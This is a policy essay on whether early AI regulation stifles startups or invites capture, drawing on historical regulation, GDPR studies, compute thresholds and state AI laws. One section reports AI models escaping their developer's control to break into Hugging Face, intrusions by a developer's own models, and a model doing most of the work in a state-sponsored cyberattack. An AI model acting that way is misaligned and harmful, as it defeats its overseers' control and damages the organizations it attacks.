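In a July 2024 podcast about supporting Trump, Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Ben Horowitz compared early AI rules with banning the first cars. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes the podcast at length in an attack on the firm's founders. In Horowitz's example, lawmakers outlaw all cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and can't be controlled. He thought people who feared a sentient model were making the same mistake and would sacrifice useful products such as AI tutors. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," he said.

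In the early years of the car, lawmakers had options between banning it and doing nothing. In 1901 Connecticut set speed limits of 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 in the country, and other states soon required registration or licenses. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and the industry boomed. Britain better supports Horowitz's argument. An 1865 law written with heavy steam vehicles in mind limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not exempt light cars until 1896.

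Horowitz's preferred course also has a precedent in car safety. Congress passed the first general federal law on car safety in 1966, the year after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting it. By then the car industry was about 70 years old, and the country had recorded its millionth traffic death fifteen years earlier.

It is hard to say how many lives an earlier law would have saved. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 without federal safety standards, and to 1.1 by 2014 with them, a decline of about 3% a year in both periods. But the rate had been rising for several years before Congress acted, so the old trend might not have continued. Peltzman, the economist who modeled regulators' political support, argued in 1975 that drivers with safer cars took more risks and canceled out the benefit. The federal safety agency later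 estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, though that figure includes lives saved by equipment that carmakers installed before any rule required it.

Early regulators of the car might have worried about the wrong danger. The American Enterprise Institute's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* points out that the car's most serious long-term risk turned out to be carbon emissions. Nobody in 1901 would have written a rule against those. But lawmakers could see the danger of crashes from the start, and a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't address a technology's worst risk.

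### The internet in the 1990s

Thierer's main example is the commercial internet. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that "the private sector should lead" and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. American companies went on to dominate the internet, and Thierer doubts that this would have happened without Section 230.

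This example fits badly with the argument that existing law is enough. In 1995 a New York court applied ordinary defamation law to the online service Prodigy and held that it could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress wrote Section 230 largely to reverse that result. So lawmakers did intervene early, displacing existing law to benefit a young industry. Congress also passed laws on online copyright and children's privacy in 1998.

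Regulation of the telephone industry also helped the early internet. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made AT&T accept other companies' devices on its network, which opened the way for independent modems. The FCC later exempted internet providers from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to reach local customers. Without these rules, telephone companies might have decided who could go online and at what price.

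Light regulation did not keep the market open permanently. Google and Facebook grew up under it and became the incumbents that later startups complained about. Congress debated a general privacy law for more than two decades without passing one, while an advertising industry built on personal data gained the money to fight such a law. This roughly matches Collingridge's prediction that a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established.

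### Gurley's examples

Gurley's "2,851 Miles" talk supplied most of the cases that investors now repeat. He started with Tropos, the Wi-Fi company that lost business when telephone and cable companies lobbied against city networks. A 2004 Pennsylvania law restricted other cities, but Verizon agreed to let Philadelphia go ahead. The internet provider EarthLink built much of Philadelphia's network with Tropos equipment, then gave up in 2008 after too few customers signed up.

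Gurley also said, according to a machine-written summary on the video site TubeGraph, that the four largest telecom companies had 48% of their market at the time of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and 85% some years later, although Congress had promised more competition. Section 230 was part of the same act. Thierer and Gurley can both be right about the act because the act's provisions did different things, but one can't use it as evidence for or against regulation in general.

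His next case was medical-records software. A 2009 law paid doctors up to $44,000 for adopting it. This Week Health's *Bill Gurley discusses 'Regulatory Capture' and Epic's dominance in healthcare* (2023) reports that he suspects officials based the required features on those of Epic, the market leader. Epic's chief executive sat on a federal advisory committee on health technology. The company had a motive and an opportunity to shape the rule, but this does not prove that it did.

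Gurley's strongest case may be the rapid Covid test, because it allows a comparison between two countries. He said Germany had validated 96 of 122 suppliers and its tests cost less than a euro each, while American buyers initially had three suppliers and paid several times as much. But Germany still checked the tests, and shoppers would have struggled to identify the 26 that fell short.

Blank adds AT&T, calling it the best example of premature regulation. In 1921 the government accepted the company's argument that telephone service was a natural monopoly, and AT&T kept its dominance until 1984. But the telephone was already 45 years old in 1921, Epic was 30 when Congress began its subsidies, and by Gurley's account the method behind the Covid test was about 80 years old. These cases are evidence that incumbents can use government against rivals, which can happen at any age, but they provide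 little evidence about whether rules come too early. Gurley's proposed remedy also addressed influence rather than timing. According to Mollman, he wanted the public to learn of political donations as soon as they arrive.

### Meatpacking in 1906

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat plants. In June Congress required federal inspection of meat that crossed state lines or went abroad. Some historians, including James Harvey Young, regard the law as a response to a real danger. Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the big packers had wanted inspection all along, to create a cartel that the government would enforce.

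Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024) agrees with Kolko that the big packers gained from federal meat inspection, but finds that they never lobbied for a cartel. They had supported inspection of exports after Germany and other countries banned American pork. The bans helped cut meat exports from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. An 1891 law funded export inspection with taxes, and exports recovered. In 1906 the Senate passed a tougher bill that would have made the packers pay for inspection. Their allies in the House restored public funding, and the packers also asked Congress to bring smaller firms under the same rules.

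According to Newman, the law then hurt small packers. The Agriculture Department could refuse to send an inspector to a plant it considered too small, which ended the plant's interstate business. New sanitary standards also required costly rebuilding. The number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while the profits of Armour, one of the largest, rose from 6% of net worth to more than 9%.

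Those figures support the charge of entry-barrier capture better than most of the critics' examples, but a packer that stopped selling across state lines could still sell at home, so 623 firms did not necessarily close. Newman is a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute and argues that cooking made most diseased meat safe, although he concedes that the big packers sold infected pork and that inspection improved quality. The big Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919. With the inspection law still in force, it then fell to 58% by 1929 as refrigerated trucks and grocery chains helped their rivals.

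Congress acted against the packers' market power only in 1921, with the Packers and Stockyards Act. Herrine (2025) calls the act a belated response to the industry's consolidation, whereas Newman attributes it to ranchers and grocers seeking favors of their own. Newman says the packers used the courts to delay and weaken its enforcement for more than a decade, which is the kind of difficulty Collingridge expected when regulation comes late.

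### Aviation in 1926

Thierer says in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* that "under a strict application of the precautionary principle, planes, trains, and automobiles" would all have been illegal. That may be true, but the airplane became a business under an early federal law that the aviation industry had requested.

In the early 1920s almost anyone in the United States could fly paying passengers in a war-surplus plane, and frequent crashes frightened customers and investors. Aviation companies asked for federal rules. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 had the Commerce Department license pilots, certify aircraft, set traffic rules, build navigation aids, and publish the causes of accidents. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929.

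The law was one of several causes, along with new government airmail contracts, better aircraft and the excitement that followed Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight in 1927. Still, the case shows that early safety rules do not always stunt a young industry. Buyers who cannot tell a safe plane from a dangerous one may avoid both, so a rule that removes the dangerous ones can enlarge the market.

Aviation also helps distinguish safety rules from rules on entry. The 1926 act probably drove out some stunt pilots who could not meet its standards, but it did not limit the number of airlines. The federal board that kept out new carriers got its power from a separate 1938 law. When Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, it kept the safety rules.

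### Nuclear power

Few industries have faced strict regulation as early as nuclear power did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but only with a federal license, and the first full-scale American nuclear power plant opened three years later. Between 1979 and 2011, the government issued no construction permits for new reactors.

Nuclear power's safety record is good. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that projected deaths are zero. Even Chernobyl's projected toll of about 4,000 is lower than the 13,200 deaths caused by pollution from American coal plants in 2010 alone. The article credits precautions built into equipment, training and procedures, but warns that a few decades may be too short to judge a system whose worst accidents are so rare.

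Critics of regulation can use the same numbers to argue that if strict rules made utilities burn coal instead of uranium, the rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented. How much the rules contributed to nuclear power's decline is disputed. Utilities had begun canceling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers caused more than half of the increase in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

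### What the cases can settle

The two sides often choose cases that do not involve young technologies:

| Rule | Age of the technology or industry | Main question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Meat inspection, 1906 | About 30 years | Who gains from safety rules |
| Telephone monopoly, 1921 | 45 years | Protection from competitors |
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 23 years, with few passenger airlines | Early safety rules |
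| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | Three years before the first full-scale US plant | Early licensing |
| Car safety, 1966 | About 70 years | The cost of waiting |
| Section 230 and the Clinton framework, 1996–97 | A few years after the internet opened to business | Early protection from liability |
| Medical-records subsidies, 2009 | About 30 years | Subsidies and incumbents |

Only aviation, nuclear power and the internet are direct tests of early policy. Aviation grew quickly under federal safety rules, the internet grew quickly with few rules of its own, and nuclear power became safe but stopped growing. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule. If early rules had helped ten technologies and harmed ten others, each side could still cite ten true examples to support its view.

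None of these cases shows what would have happened under different rules. Aviation might have grown even faster without the 1926 act, and the internet might have had as many startups and less surveillance with an early privacy law. Comparisons between countries help somewhat, but Europe and the United States differ in many ways besides regulation. The cases are more useful for showing how particular kinds of rules can help or harm. Limits on entry and rules that depended on scarce inspectors protected incumbents, while published accident reports and standards open to any qualified firm protected them much less.

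### How the claim of speculative harm has aged

The investor Elad Gil (2023), in *AI Regulation*, thought it was too early to regulate because nobody had tangible examples of the feared harms happening with any frequency. These harms included misinformation, bias, biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks and existential risk. Casado (2024) made a similar demand for evidence on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz that December, in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*.

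The argument no longer held for cyberattacks by late 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations, and that the model had carried out most of the work. The Hugging Face attack and the intrusions by Anthropic's own models came to light in 2026. Horowitz said in 2024 that nobody had built anything on the way to sentience. Whether or not that is still true, the models that entered Hugging Face escaped their developer's control without needing to be sentient.

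The evidence on biological weapons concerns AI models' capabilities more than actual harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both decisions reflect the companies' judgments about their own products, and no one has publicly tied a mass-casualty biological attack to AI.

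Human extinction from AI remains a forecast. Waiting for examples of harm before regulating is reasonable when early accidents are small and society can recover from them, but not when the first occurrence would be final. Critics may still think extinction too unlikely to justify a rule, but they then have to argue about its probability rather than point out that it hasn't happened yet.

This does not vindicate every rule that advocates proposed in 2023. The harm turned out to be real in the attack on Hugging Face, but a license required only before release, for example, would not have prevented it, because the model involved was still in testing.

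### Rules that aged badly

Fixed computing thresholds are the clearest example of rules that aged badly. Biden's October 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six operations by the parameters active at each step and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, that gives

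6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. A month later DeepSeek used that model to build R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several math and coding tests. R1 came out on January 20, 2025, the day Trump rescinded the order. The American threshold, set fifteen months earlier to cover only future models, was by then too high to cover a model close to the frontier.

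Rules on use can become outdated too. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted systems by intended purpose, much as American critics of regulating AI development would prefer. The draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single purpose, so lawmakers had to add that chapter before they adopted the act in 2024.

### Sunset clauses, disclosure and revision

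Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, rarely end a rule that an industry likes, so they may not resolve the fear of outdated rules. In 1957 Congress limited nuclear companies' accident liability for ten years, expecting private insurers to take over after that. It has renewed the limit repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another forty years. The ban on special internet taxes, which Thierer praises, began in 1998 as a three-year measure and became permanent in 2016.

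A sunset clause threatens rules an industry dislikes more than rules it likes, because the industry only has to block renewal to end them. It would therefore protect only weakly against entry-barrier capture and would make corrosive capture easier. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring an independent review before a rule expires, or by letting the old rule continue until Congress votes.

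Rules that begin with disclosure are a better answer to the claim that harms are speculative. They require developers to report incidents and publish test results before lawmakers decide whether to regulate how models are built. Officials can then learn about the technology while it is still easy to change, without committing anyone to a particular design. The accident reports published under the Air Commerce Act are a precedent. Critics such as Casado who want evidence-based policy have good reason to support such a rule, since victims of AI break-ins do not always notice them.

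A company that must disclose what it finds may look less carefully, especially if a report could lead to a lawsuit. Lawmakers can respond by requiring certain tests or by protecting companies that report promptly from some penalties. But companies report incidents after they happen, so disclosure alone cannot prevent a disaster that happens without warning.

Revising rules periodically has worked at least once for a young technology. In 1974 leading biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Two years later the National Institutes of Health issued strict rules for the laboratories it funded. It began relaxing them in 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated, and the American biotechnology industry emerged in the same years. The agency could issue and relax the rules without a new act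 of Congress, and most of the early research depended on its money. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a regulator would need legal powers to have similar influence.

Both computing thresholds came with ways to revise them. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update its threshold regularly, but the order did not last long enough for this to matter. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it. Such powers help regulators update outdated rules, but companies can lobby over every revision. Congress could reduce the opportunity for lobbying by fixing a rule's purpose in the statute, letting an agency set the number, and requiring the agency to publish its evidence for each change.

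## Statistical studies: what regulation costs small firms and new entrants

Economists estimate a law's effect on an industry by comparing firms that the law covers with similar firms that it does not cover. No government has randomly assigned companies to an AI safety law, so the evidence comes from natural experiments with other laws.

The most studied example in technology is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It gives people the right to see, correct and erase their personal data, often requires companies to get consent before using that data, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

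The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose European startups close 100 investment deals a month before a law and 90 after it, while American startups go from 100 to 120. If European deals would have grown as American ones did without the law, they would have reached 120 a month. The estimated effect is therefore a loss of 30 deals a month, or 25%.

This works only if the two regions would have followed the same trend without the law and if the law did not affect the comparison group. The second condition can easily fail for investment, because investors can move money between regions. If they shift 10 deals from Europe to America, Europe ends up with 90 and America with 110. The method would then give a loss of 20, twice the actual loss of 10.

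### GDPR and venture investment

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR enforcement began, European startups closed 17.6% fewer deals a week and raised 39.6% less money per deal, relative to American startups. A simpler statistical model put the fall in the number of deals at about 9%.

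The published version covered January 2014 to April 2019 and found a larger effect. European startups closed 26.1% fewer deals a month than American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 30% for companies up to three years old, 31% for those that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes it less likely that they reflect something specific to America. The timing also suggests that GDPR was the cause, because the effects were much smaller after the EU adopted the law in 2016 than after enforcement began in 2018, according to the abstract of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*.

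These are the critics' best numbers, but they probably overstate the investment lost worldwide. Jia, Jin and Wagman warned in 2018 that their method would overstate the damage if the missing European money went to American startups. They also noted that fewer deals could be good for society if some of the lost companies would have done harm. The first draft did not show that GDPR affected young companies most. Deals fell by 19% for companies up to three years old and by almost 30% for those aged nine or more, with no significant change for companies between those ages. Wagman had support from Data Catalyst, a group that works on data policy.

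In a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (June 2025 draft), Jia, Jin and colleagues found that American investors led 20.6% fewer European deals after GDPR, relative to deals in the United States. The fall for European investors was 13% and not statistically significant. Americans more often joined deals that a European investor led.

In a later version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) added a third comparison, between industries that use a lot of personal data and industries that use little. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European startups equally, such as a weak economy. Deals that included American investors but no European ones still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries.

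American investors probably pulled back more than European ones because they found it harder to judge whether a startup complied with an unfamiliar law that courts had yet to interpret. Paperwork alone would not explain the difference, since a startup has the same forms to fill in whoever owns it. Vague rules create this kind of uncertainty, but so does relying on lawsuits, as many critics of AI regulation would prefer, because investors cannot easily predict what a jury will consider reasonable care in testing a model.

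### GDPR and the app market

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. By the end of 2018 the store had lost almost a third of its apps, and the number of new ones had fallen by 47.2%.

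The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of total usage. The loss of new apps may have mattered more, because the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that prevents many failures also prevents some successful ones. Venture investors make the same argument about startups. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, leaving aside any gain in privacy.

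Apps unaffected by GDPR were hard to find for comparison, since the law covers any developer with European users. In the year after enforcement began, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the share ranged from 38% to 50%. Either GDPR affected developers almost everywhere or something else was removing apps.

Google was itself removing apps. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that in December 2017 Google had announced the first removal of outdated apps in the store's ten years. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before enforcement began. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop.

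Some of the evidence still points to GDPR. Apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that did not. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. The number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, and Google's purge cannot explain that drop. But the number of new apps had started falling in both stores well before May 2018, and in 2017 Apple had begun rejecting apps made from templates. GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, though by less than half, and the evidence that it drove out a third of existing apps is weak.

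### GDPR and concentration among web vendors

Websites use outside vendors for advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 sites just before enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began and repeatedly afterward. Within about a week, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4.

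They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Three vendors with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give an index of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index rose by 17% because sites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones. It would have stayed the same if every vendor had lost the same proportion of its customers. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

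The final version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), reported that both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The study has no comparison group, but the drop was so sudden that few other explanations fit. The shares count websites rather than revenue, so they do not show how much money moved to Google and Facebook.

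Concentration rose mainly because of choices that websites made, whether or not they asked visitors for consent. A site that shares data with a vendor also shares some legal risk, and may trust a well-known company to comply. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier could reason the same way, even if the law exempts small suppliers. The exemption might even hurt small suppliers, because they would have no audit to show customers. A table of compliance costs would miss this barrier to entry, because it is not a compliance expense. The barrier is evidence of capture only if large companies sought the rule in order to create it.

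### Compliance costs by size of firm

Other economists have measured the burden of regulation as a whole. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They estimated the share of each firm's wage bill that went to tasks related to regulation. The average was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly they defined those tasks.

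In these data, the share of wages spent on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees, then falls, whereas a purely fixed cost would take the largest share from the smallest firms. In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang estimate that the share is 47% higher for firms with about 500 employees than for the smallest firms, and 18% higher than for the largest. This implies that the share is about 25% higher for the largest firms than for the smallest (1.47 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.25).

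Many federal rules exempt small businesses, which explains much of the rise. Fixed costs help explain the fall, because a large firm can hand compliance to specialists and spread their salaries over more work. The researchers found no sign that inspectors were easier on small firms.

Their method probably understates the burden on newcomers. Their summary for the Cato Institute lists several costs that the method leaves out, including the one-time expense of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. The method also counts only existing firms, so it misses entrepreneurs who gave up after reading the rules.

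### Whether regulation explains the decline in new firms

New workplaces made up 13.7% of all American workplaces in 1980 and 11.7% just before the recession of 2008. In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) tested the popular explanation that regulation caused this decline. They used RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and estimates which industries each rule affects. Across 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, they found no significant link between the growth of regulation and the startup rate, which fell in heavily and lightly regulated industries alike. Tabarrok generally favors free markets, so the result did not suit his politics.

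In 2017, James Bailey and Diana Thomas used nearly the same data as Goldschlag and Tabarrok and found that a 10% increase in regulation was associated with 0.5% fewer new firms and 0.9% less hiring. Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse, in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism* (2020), attributed the conflicting results to how each pair measured entry. Bailey and Thomas assumed that a given increase in regulation deters the same percentage of new firms in every industry. Goldschlag and Tabarrok assumed that it lowers every industry's startup rate by the same number of percentage points. A fall of two points halves entry in an industry with a 4% startup rate but reduces it by only a fifth in one with a 10% rate. Chambers and his coauthors, writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, let the effect vary between industries and over time, and found that more regulation was associated with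 fewer startups.

The two original results are closer than they look because Goldschlag and Tabarrok's estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval includes a drop in the startup rate of up to 0.13 percentage points for a 10% increase in regulation. Bailey and Thomas's figure for the same increase is well within that range, at about 0.05 points when the startup rate is at its average of 10.6%. Their effect is also small, since the regulation index grew by about 3.3% a year, which implies only about 2% fewer new firms after fourteen years. Federal regulation may have deterred some entrepreneurs, but neither result indicates that it was the main cause of the national decline.

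A rule can also help large firms without changing the total number of new firms. In *The Failure of Free Entry*, Gutiérrez and Philippon found in four decades of data that regulation reduced the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, particularly in industries that spent heavily on lobbying. This pattern fits entry-barrier capture better than the findings of the GDPR studies do.

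The GDPR studies report large effects from one law, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok found none from all federal rules together. Both findings can be right, because an average over thousands of rules includes many that cost little and some that help newcomers, such as antitrust rules. GDPR was also unusually broad, and most of its measured effects come from the first year or so. Which companies an AI law covers and what it requires of them are more useful for predicting its effects than findings about regulation in general.

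### How many companies AI rules reach

GDPR applies to a dentist with a patient list as well as to Google, but most recent American proposals on frontier AI apply only above a threshold, usually based on the computing power used in training.

When the Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to carry out Biden's Executive Order 14110, it estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models (10²⁶ operations) or computing clusters. But the order reached at least one small company, because it set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological data. EvolutionaryScale, a startup, had used about ten times that amount for its protein model ESM3.

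California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets two tiers of requirements. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to move it closer to California's law and adopt the $500 million revenue threshold.

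Three main proposals were before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The estimates below for these proposals assume a cutoff similar to California's.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Who is covered | Main duty | Companies reached (rough estimate) |
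|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Reports to the government | Up to about 15 |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports | 5 to 12 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with a $500 million revenue test | Published safety plans, incident reports | 5 to 12 |
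| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Frontier developers | Audits, incident reports | 5 to 12 |
| MONITOR Act | Senate proposal | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release | 5 to 12 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies, liability | 5 to 12 |

The lower figure counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), all five of which almost certainly exceed both of California's cutoffs. The higher figure adds companies that may exceed them, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and a few large Chinese developers. Officials gave Perault a similar range of three to seven companies.

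A law that covers only a dozen companies, such as SB 53, cannot directly affect thousands of startups as GDPR did. A natural experiment on SB 53 may also never produce a clear result, because with so few companies, one merger or successful product could affect the data more than the law does.

### What the rules would cost

Published estimates vary widely because they cover different duties. The Commerce Department estimated that companies would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year complying with its 2024 reporting rule. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or $50,000 at $150 an hour. The estimate excludes the safety tests that companies would report on.

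Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act vary widely with their assumptions. In 2021 the European Commission put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation, put it at up to €400,000 for a small company. Most of the gap comes from the cost of building a quality-management system, which some companies already have. Both estimates concern uses such as hiring software, so neither is a good guide to the cost of auditing a frontier model.

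The MONITOR Act could cost a developer much more than an audit would, because the developer would have to wait for approval. A startup that spends $20 million a month and waits two months for permission to release its only product spends $40 million while it has nothing to sell. A large company can keep earning money from its older models while it waits. The critics therefore have a stronger case against licensing than against disclosure, even if both apply to the same companies.

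### Whether thresholds protect startups

Critics reply that a threshold protects startups only for a while, partly because, as Ball noted, computing keeps getting cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the price falls by 30% a year, the same run costs about $23 million after five years, which many venture-backed startups could afford. California's revenue test would still exempt them from the heavier duties, but not the lighter ones.

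Lawmakers could also lower a threshold on purpose, though they have also raised some. In 2018 Congress raised the asset level at which banks automatically face the Dodd-Frank Act's strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. In 2020 California voters doubled one of the thresholds for coverage under the state's privacy law, the number of consumers whose data a business handles. An AI disaster could produce pressure for much wider coverage whether or not a narrower law already existed.

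Critics also expect covered developers to pass their costs on to startups, but the direct effect should be small. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends $10 million on compliance and recovers all of it through higher prices, a startup that pays that developer $2 million a year would pay about $2,000 more.

New contract terms may matter more than prices. Before GDPR took effect, many startups relied on large platforms to show them how to comply, but Jia and colleagues note that many platforms announced their plans only around the enforcement date. A frontier developer facing new duties might likewise restrict what its customers can build or demand records of how they use a model. A startup with a single supplier would have to accept the new terms or rebuild its product.

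The data best support the objection about midsize challengers. In Trebbi and colleagues' study, firms with about 500 employees bore the heaviest burden, and model developers such as Mistral and Cohere had several hundred employees each in 2025. A company of that size may be too big for an exemption but too small to spread the cost as Google can.

A threshold can change how companies behave without doing much economic damage. In France, extra labor rules begin at 50 employees, and an unusually large number of firms have exactly 49. Economists who modeled those rules estimated that removing them would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. An AI developer close to $500 million in revenue, with investors who expect it to reach billions, would probably pay for compliance and keep growing.

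### Competition among model developers

The charge that regulation will protect a cartel also depends on how competitive the market is now. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" in August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He cited new models arriving almost weekly from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Asked whether four or five major developers were enough, he declined to name a number but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

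Market shares are less reassuring, although they also show how quickly a leader can lose its position. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 2,770 (1,600 + 729 + 441), above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the merger guidelines that American antitrust agencies adopted in 2023. But by the same firm's estimates, OpenAI had held 50% in 2023 and Anthropic only 12%.

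Ferguson saw more danger in the supply of chips, energy and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze the developers that depend on it. If he is right, a compliance cost of a few million dollars is a minor obstacle to a new frontier developer, which must first obtain well over $100 million worth of computing power. The same cost would be a bigger burden for a company that adapts existing models cheaply, if a badly drawn threshold covered it.

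The critics' suspicion can still be reasonable when competition is strong, because a developer that could lose its lead within two years has more reason to want a barrier against rivals than one with a secure monopoly. But SB 53 had been in force for more than seven months when Ferguson spoke. His remarks are only weak evidence about the law's effects, since nobody knows how many competitors there would have been without it, but they count against the prediction that a safety law aimed at the largest developers would quickly turn them into a cartel.

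## Interviews, documents and surveys: who shapes AI policy

Statistics on past laws can show how a rule affected small companies but not who persuaded lawmakers to write it that way. To find out who influences AI policy, researchers have interviewed policy experts, coded news reports and read the comments that companies send to federal agencies. These researchers mostly describe pressure for weaker rules or none, whereas venture capitalists who allege regulatory capture expect the leading developers to press for stricter rules.

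### Channels of influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews conducted in January and February 2024 by Kevin Wei, a fellow at the research organization RAND, and three coauthors at Harvard. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, staff of American and European think tanks, and grantmakers at a foundation. Wei asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. He then showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

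Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. They named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and industry funding of academic research in 10. In nine, they named control over information, for example when a developer keeps quiet about its training data. Experts in only four interviews thought donations and gifts were already important.

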